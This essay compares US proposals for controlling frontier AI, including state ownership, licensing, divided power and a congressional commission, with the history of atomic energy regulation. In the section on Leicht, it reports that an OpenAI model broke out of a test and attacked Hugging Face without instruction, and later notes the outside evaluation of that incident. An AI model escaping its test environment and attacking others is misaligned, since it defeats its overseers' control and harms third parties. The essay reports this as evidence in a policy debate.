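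The draft's threshold limits when the government can block a model, and the company would still be liable for smaller disasters, so Ackerman is unfair to describe it as permission to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. The draft is weaker on evaluators, who could certify themselves and be paid by the companies they check. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

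Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a defence by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz thinks the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He points out that the government already did this to Fable 5, but without a proper procedure. A suspension that expired within days unless a judge confirmed it would meet much of Anthropic's concern and most of Mowshowitz's.

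Cimino also cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for overriding state law, but it fits Anthropic's draft poorly. The federal government took charge of reactor safety, and a federal agency could refuse to license any reactor. Under the draft, states would lose powers, but no federal agency could block a model on its own authority. Cimino has conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

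### Private companies without central control

Adam Thierer rejects both state ownership and licensing in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He counts government shareholdings as "soft" nationalisation. He argues that markets reveal what works because many firms try different things and some fail. Officials who own or license an industry have to pick the winners instead, he says, and companies then focus on pleasing them. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

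He worries most about political control of speech. The Trump administration has taken stakes in about a dozen companies, and he reports that it used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. An administration with similar influence over an AI company could press it to change its models' answers.

Thierer draws on the history of airlines, broadcasting and utilities. In his R Street Institute essay, he quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set air fares and routes, and concluded that the only remedy was to abolish it. OODA Loop draws a similar lesson from atomic energy, rejecting the Atomic Energy Commission as a model and calling for market-driven experimentation.

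The airline example only partly supports Thierer's argument. Congress abolished the board that controlled fares, but another federal agency went on certifying aircraft as safe. Nuclear power is an imperfect example too, because its manufacturers and utilities wanted private ownership but in 1957 would not go ahead until Congress limited their liability for accidents.

### Power divided among several bodies

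In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht starts from the prediction that the government will take control of frontier AI regardless of what anyone writes about it. He argues that states have always absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence, and that AI now threatens it. He cites an OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to.

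In Leicht's account, the takeover has begun without a law. Officials stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to its restricted hacking model and told OpenAI to delay a release. The companies complied because they feared something worse and because the risks alarmed them too. A recent executive order tells the National Security Agency to define which models concern national security. Leicht expects officials who see every model first to start delaying releases, even if the law calls the review voluntary. He adds that a government could use advanced AI to monitor everyone else's access to it, which might make government control permanent.

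He does not think anyone can stop this, so he wants to spread the power around:

- Civilian agencies should keep a share of the work, because Congress and the public can see little of what intelligence agencies do.
- Congress should pass a law soon, and he thinks the FRONTIER Act is the best candidate.
- Outside evaluators should become so good at testing models that the government cannot claim a monopoly of expertise.
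- Whistleblowers need protection, and an independent body should investigate accidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aircraft.

The 1946 Act is the nearest nuclear parallel, although all its bodies were inside the government. It surrounded the president with a civilian commission, a military committee, scientific advisers and a committee of Congress. This divided power thoroughly on paper, but in practice the same few people came to share both the secrets and the decisions, which is what worries Leicht about classification.

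### Would a state or a company be more likely to abuse sole control?

The nuclear record is a proper test of Thierer's fear of the government but not of Ackerman's fear of private owners, because no American company has ever controlled a nuclear bomb.

The strongest evidence in the state's favour is that no president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and that Truman took the decision away from officers who were preparing a third attack. But behind the secrecy that surrounded the weapons, the government hid the plutonium injections from the public, failed to warn uranium miners properly and punished Oppenheimer after he gave unwelcome advice. Those episodes support Thierer. General Electric's threat in 1957 supports Ackerman, though less strongly, because it shows a company using its importance to shift a risk onto the public, and a company with the only frontier model could ask for more.

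Ackerman wants "the people" to win, but the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president. A federal judge found that the administration that would use those powers had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. Public ownership under a statute, with duties to Congress, would be a much better proposal. The 1946 Act at least followed public hearings and a vote.

### Is one programme safer than several?

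A single state programme is easier to stop than several private ones. In 1949 the atomic energy commissioners could ask Truman whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, and his refusal would have halted the work. Five competing AI companies have no common head who could make such a decision. But Truman approved the bomb because the Soviet Union could build one, and the same argument could be made about China even if the state owned frontier AI. The single atomic programme also failed to keep its secrets, as Klaus Fuchs passed them to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos.

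Competition did not make the weapons programme more cautious. When Teller's allies won him a second laboratory, the country gained another team of bomb designers. This counts against any simple claim that several developers are safer than one.

The emergency cooling dispute is better evidence for Thierer's side, though it concerns research rather than ownership. The Commission cut safety research and then tried to hide the poor results of the Idaho tests. A second, independently funded group could have repeated those tests. The record therefore supports having several groups check a technology more than it supports having several groups race to build it. Leicht gives an example of such checking from 2026, when the outside organisations Redwood Research and METR had the task of evaluating what had gone wrong at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

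### Does a civilian agency stay independent of those it serves?

The nuclear evidence on whether a civilian agency can stand up to the military and industry is plentiful and mostly discouraging. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to make weapons to military specifications, and by the middle of the decade it had stopped seriously contesting custody of them. It was no firmer with industry. In 1956 it approved the Lake Erie reactor even though its own safety advisers said they lacked the information to call it safe. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy might have corrected this, but it was promoting the same programmes.

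There are exceptions. Three commissioners opposed the hydrogen bomb despite heavy military pressure. The reactor advisers gave an honest opinion in 1956, and Senator Anderson then made such reports public by law. The advisers had no programme to protect and did not work for the utility whose reactor they were judging.

Neither current AI proposal fully reflects this experience. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would put the Commerce Department in charge, though one of its main purposes is to promote American business. Congress separated promotion from regulation in 1974 because combining them had worked badly. The outside evaluators that Leicht relies on have a similar conflict of interest if the companies choose and pay them. Licensing the evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act would, helps somewhat, but it would help more if a regulator assigned them to companies and collected the fees itself.

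### A commission to decide

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a way to settle these questions. Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, wants Congress to create a bipartisan commission and give it six months to make a first report, so that the new Congress can legislate in the spring. Its members would include congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts and people from public interest groups and companies, AI developers among them. She would have it answer four questions:

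- What should the federal government do, and what abilities does it lack?
- What do developers owe the public, what do those who deploy AI owe, and how should the law enforce it?
- How should companies, agencies and allies share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird would require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies without waiting for the report. Her precedents are the commission that reconsidered the intelligence agencies after the Cold War and the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second is a mixed precedent because Congress did not adopt its main proposals for reforming congressional oversight.

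She also argues that when an industry warns about its own products, the debate over whether to act should end. She may be right, but Anthropic's draft shows that a company can ask for regulation and still want terms that suit it. Developers on the commission would know the technology best, but they would also have the most to gain from a weak result.

Two committees from 1945 are closer models. The Interim Committee worked in private, and the resulting bill failed once outsiders read it. McMahon's Senate committee spent weeks learning the physics, held public hearings and produced the bill that became law. Baird's commission would do better to follow McMahon's committee.

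Leicht would probably object to the delay. He thinks the executive will gather more power while Congress waits for the midterm elections and a new session, and that laws passed in a panic, such as the Patriot Act of 2001, tend to add to that power. The history of the 1946 Act supports both of them. If Congress had voted as quickly as the War Department wanted, military officers could have run the new agency. But the Army kept the programme while Congress deliberated, and the spy scare of February 1946 came before the final vote and made the Act's secrecy rules much harsher.
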